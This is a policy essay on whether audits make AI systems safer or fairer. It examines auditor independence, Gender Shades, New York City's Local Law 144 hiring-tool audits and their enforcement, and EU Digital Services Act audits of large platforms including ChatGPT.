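Companies also pay for their own financial audits, and those audits are still useful, though they improved only after a disaster. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while Enron was paying it more for consulting than for auditing. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, banned those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors.

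AI auditing has some of the same conflicts of interest as financial auditing but few of its protections, and new independence rules such as California's address only part of the difference. A financial auditor applies detailed accounting rules and can ask a bank to confirm how much money a company has, but no outsider holds a second copy of a chatbot's conversations for an AI auditor to check. Investors read audit reports closely and can sue over false accounts, whereas most parents will never read an AI audit. False accounts also tend to be discovered when the money runs out, but if a chatbot overlooks a teenager's hints, nobody may ever connect what happens to her with the chatbot.

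Changing who picks and pays auditors can make their reports more truthful. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

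A regulator could try the same with chatbots, but it would need enough competent auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and few firms could provide that. Random assignment might also send a team without clinicians to examine a crisis protocol. A second team would need access to the same version of the chatbot to repeat the measurements, so the operator would have to preserve it.

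### When a flawed audit is worse than none

Defenders of imperfect audits reply that even a lenient auditor finds some faults. An auditor who only reads the records may still notice that nobody reviews crisis flags on Saturday nights, and the operator can fix that within a week. Audits may also deter misconduct, because a company that expects an outsider to rerun some of its tests has less reason to exaggerate the results. These arguments are convincing as long as people don't trust the product more than the audit justifies.

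An audit can lead to improvements and still increase total harm if false reassurance draws in more users. Suppose that 1,000 children in crisis use a chatbot each year, with one conversation per child, and it mishandles 10% of those conversations. An audit leads to fixes that reduce the rate to 8%, so 20 fewer children would receive a bad response if use stayed the same. But the operator advertises the audit, more parents allow the app, and 1,500 children in crisis now use it. The chatbot then mishandles 120 conversations a year instead of 100. At these rates, the audit does more harm than good if it increases use by more than 25%. This assumes that the additional children would otherwise have come to no harm. If they would have used a worse chatbot, the audit may still have helped.

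A flawed audit can also do harm by replacing better scrutiny. A regulator might postpone its own inspection because a report already exists, or a school might skip the trial it had planned. The risk is greatest when the audit never covered the harm people worry about, because it then reassures them with no prospect of fixing the problem. A badge that says only "independently audited" can lead people to assume that the audit covered that harm. A parent would learn more from one sentence saying that the auditor tested written English conversations in which teenagers stated their danger openly, but not voice calls or conversations in which they only hinted at it.

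## Have audits made AI systems safer or fairer?

Some AI systems have become fairer after an audit, but there is little evidence that compulsory audits have made AI systems in general safer or fairer. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned auditors to AI companies, as researchers did with factories in Gujarat. The evidence therefore consists of individual cases, and it is often unclear whether the audit caused the improvement that followed.

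### Facial analysis: companies that fixed what an audit exposed

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a study of three commercial programs that classified people's sex from photographs. Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so the researchers collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each program misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but at least 20% of darker-skinned women.

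The companies then released new versions. In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
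| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

This is probably the best evidence that publishing an audit can lead companies to fix an AI system. All three companies named in the first study improved a great deal within about a year, and all three then did better than Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have started further behind or been improving just as fast. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the researchers used, so some of their gains might not carry over to blurrier or less formal pictures. In IBM's own earlier test of its new version, on a similar set of faces, the error rate for darker-skinned women was about 3.5%, far below the 17.0% that the outside researchers measured.

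The circumstances were unusually favourable because the fault was easy to measure, nobody defended it, and developers could reduce it with better training data. ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, had none of these advantages. Verma and colleagues cite it as an audit that revealed racial bias. ProPublica found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to have been rated higher risk. The developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups' reoffending rates differ, so the audit started a long argument about the right measure of fairness. Later that year, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges keep using the program as long as they received written warnings about its limits.

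### What New York City's bias audits must calculate

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

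The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The published summary must give the number of applicants in each category, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown.

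Under these rules, the auditor cannot use ethnicity guessed from names or addresses, which prevents errors that can make a real gap look smaller. The rules also disqualify any auditor who helped develop the tool or has a direct financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

Other rules make it easy to miss discrimination. An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor may also pool data from several employers, provided that the employer relying on the audit has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose ten employers each put 1,000 men and 1,000 women through the same software. Nine shortlist 30% of each group, and the tenth shortlists 30% of the men and 20% of the women. The tenth employer's impact ratio is 0.67, but it can publish the pooled ratio of 0.97 as its own.

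The law also sets no minimum ratio and requires no action on the results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without violating Local Law 144, although it might well be violating other discrimination laws. The theory was that publishing the results would lead applicants to avoid biased employers and employers to demand fairer tools.

### Why so few published audits tell us so little

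Publicity can only work if people see the audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. After checking the students' findings and asking the employers for corrections, the researchers counted 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

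The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this description, and they do not have to tell anyone what they decided.

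An employer with no published audit may therefore use no such software, may use it as only one minor factor among many, may have posted an audit that the students didn't find, or may be violating the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law. If the law covered only the 14 employers that published audits, all of them complied. If it covered 50 of the 267 employers, 28% complied, and if it covered 150, only 9% did. Even the 14 may include employers that had no duty to publish, since at least one posted its audit with a disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

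The low posting rate is thus weak evidence that employers broke the law, but good evidence that the law gave applicants very little information. Most of the students could not find the documents in the time they had, and sometimes mistook diversity statements and privacy notices for the required documents. None of the audit reports explained its figures well enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply.

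Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But this figure is also hard to interpret, because employers could choose what to publish. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the count began.

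This kind of selection can be misleading. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 of them get a ratio below 0.8. If 50 of the 60 employers with good results publish them, but one of the other 40 does, only 2% of the published reports will show a problem that 40% of the employers have. The researchers could not prove that this happened in New York, and they also say the ratios may have been measured badly.

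Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad audit result private. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. A company's lawyers may advise that breaking the audit law is safer than publishing evidence that people could use to sue the company.

### What the city's enforcers missed

A December 2025 review by New York State's Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, found that the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 was ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP had not used its own workbook for such checks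 or consulted the city's technology office.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) adds that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how employers posted the results. The violations are potential because nobody has fully investigated them. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither check could have found a company that simply ignored the law.

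DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those companies. In June 2025, then-commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the city council that DCWP had received few. But when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants would rarely complain even if the hotline worked perfectly, because most never learn that software rejected them. The small number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence of how many employers complied.

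Part of the problem was that the city gave enforcement to an agency poorly equipped for it. In Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the commissioner says that DCWP is not an expert in AI or discrimination and got no new resources to compensate. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the agency no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's office concluded instead that DCWP could have looked for violations itself but rarely did.

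DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and sometimes ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt still expect stronger enforcement, though their firm sells bias audits and would benefit from it.

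WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained a larger budget, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who had a reputation for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools along with other likely targets, such as subscriptions that are hard to cancel. These changes make it riskier for an employer to ignore Local Law 144, but they do not affect what the audits measure. A newer law, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees and leaves the audit rules for private employers unchanged.

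Nobody can say whether Local Law 144 has made hiring fairer, because no one has comparable figures from before and after it. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools, even though the city was not enforcing it. One company told the Cornell researchers that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants gained depends on what replaced the software, since human recruiters also discriminate and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

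### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has a much more demanding audit system than New York's. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission designates each service, so companies cannot decide for themselves whether the rules apply. The audits are also broader, covering the act's main duties for these services, including the duty to assess and reduce risks to children and to users' mental well-being.

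Large accounting firms do many of the audits. In the first round, whose reports came out in late 2024, EY audited Google's and Meta's services and KPMG audited TikTok. An auditor's overall opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is either of the last two, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it will not. The company must later publish the audit report and its response, though it can remove confidential information.

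The overall opinion is a poor guide to progress from year to year, because a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the whole opinion negative. A platform could correct nine of its ten failures and still get a negative opinion the following year. Even a platform with 40 duties and an independent 97% chance of satisfying the auditor on each would get a negative opinion about 70% of the time. To judge progress, readers need to compare the conclusions on individual duties and check whether the auditor used the same tests in both years.

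Compliance with the duty to reduce risks is particularly difficult to judge, because the act does not say how much reduction is enough. Auditors also have few standard tools or measures, as Verma and colleagues point out about AI audits generally. In 2021, before this system began, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that auditors could be captured by the few very large companies that would hire them.

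The clearest improvements under the act came from the Commission's own investigations. In August 2024, before the first audit reports appeared, TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission had opened a case about the scheme's addictive effects. The Commission also opened its case against X before X's first audit, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025, partly for misleading "verified" badges. The audits may have led to smaller changes that are harder to trace, and they give the Commission evidence that it would otherwise have to gather itself.

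On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot covered by these rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (PPC Land, 2026) gives the compliance deadline as the end of December 2026, while *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* (Pinsent Masons) gives January 2027. Either way, the first audit report will probably not be public until 2028.

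Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), an auditor could examine how OpenAI assessed the risk that ChatGPT would respond badly to a suicidal teenager, and what it did about that risk. But because ChatGPT is designated as a search engine, a manipulative reply might still fall outside the act's ban on dark patterns. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many such questions to stay open until the Commission begins to supervise the service.

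### A Dutch audit and a Singaporean pilot

An audit can also help people after a system has harmed them. The Dutch education agency DUO used a simple scoring rule to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming the larger grant for those living away from their parents. The rule gave more risk points to younger students, vocational students and those who lived close to their parents. It did not use ethnicity. DUO stopped using the rule in 2023 after journalists reported that the students accused of fraud were overwhelmingly from migrant families.

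The non-profit Algorithm Audit then examined the rule using group totals from the national statistics office, so it did not need to know any individual student's background. It found that the rule had selected students with a non-European migration background more often than others. The government apologised in 2024 and set aside about €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. Journalists deserve most of the credit for ending the practice, but the audit provided evidence about the whole system, where earlier suspicion had been based on individual cases. This evidence probably made it easier to justify compensating so many people.

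Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran in 2025, paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The main results were practical lessons. For example, ready-made test data seldom suit a particular product, and testers often need to look at the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. The pilot showed that such testing is feasible for ordinary companies, but it was not designed to find out whether the tested products were later safer or fairer than untested ones.

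### Should audits be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory audits argue that without them, companies choose their own tests, define harm for themselves and ask the public to trust the results. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, points out that companies can also withdraw access they grant voluntarily. Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers studying its political advertising in 2021, Twitter began charging academics for data in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Belli would prefer a system closer to EU food regulation, in which the law defines what is safe and public authorities take their own samples.

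Gender Shades supports the case for compulsory audits by showing that outsiders can find faults that companies have missed or tolerated. But no law required the study, and the researchers could do it because anyone could send photographs to the programs. Outsiders cannot study private conversations or an employer's rejected applicants in this way, so the case for compulsion is strongest where only the company has the evidence.

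Business groups object to the cost of audits and the state of the field. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter about an early draft of Adam's Law, argues that audits need clear standards and are ill suited to a question as complex as how a product affects children. It says that companies under the Digital Services Act have spent millions of dollars on a small pool of qualified auditors, and that each audit is immediately followed by another. It also claims that outside audits generally do not advance safety.

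The complaint about standards is convincing for a duty such as not encouraging emotional reliance, but weak for one such as the two-hour limit. Cost is mainly a problem for small companies, and the Digital Services Act exempts most of them from its audits. The record so far neither proves nor refutes the claim that audits do not improve safety. New York's experience is evidence against one badly designed law more than against audits in general.

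The Chamber also warned that if companies had to publish detailed risk assessments, they would write less candidly for fear of lawsuits. In New York, some auditors' clients paid for audits and kept them private, which suggests that this fear is realistic. But the Chamber also wanted to stop the state from sharing audit reports with researchers, which would make it harder to learn whether audits work. Researchers could examine New York's law only because some reports were public, and the Comptroller found the 17 potential violations by rereading audits that the city had already checked. A regulator could reduce the conflict between candor and disclosure by collecting every result and publishing totals that do not identify companies.

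The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, says outside assessment can be useful but warns that a badly designed scheme may protect AI companies more than people. It gives New York's law as an example, saying its scope seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. This may be slightly too harsh, since some employers gave up their tools, but the warning fits the evidence well. An employer in New York can commission an audit of pooled data, publish it if the ratios look good, and point to it when a rejected applicant complains. The applicant still learns nothing about how the software treated people like her at that company.

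Lawmakers could fix much of this without waiting for better science. They could base the audit requirement on what a tool does, so that any employer whose recruiters see an automated score needs an audit, however much weight the recruiters say they give the score. They could also require each employer's own figures wherever the numbers are large enough, and a written explanation of any low ratio. If there are too few auditors to examine every company in the first year, a regulator could find out whether audits work by choosing the first group by lottery, running the same tests on all the companies' products a year later, and checking whether the audited ones had improved more.
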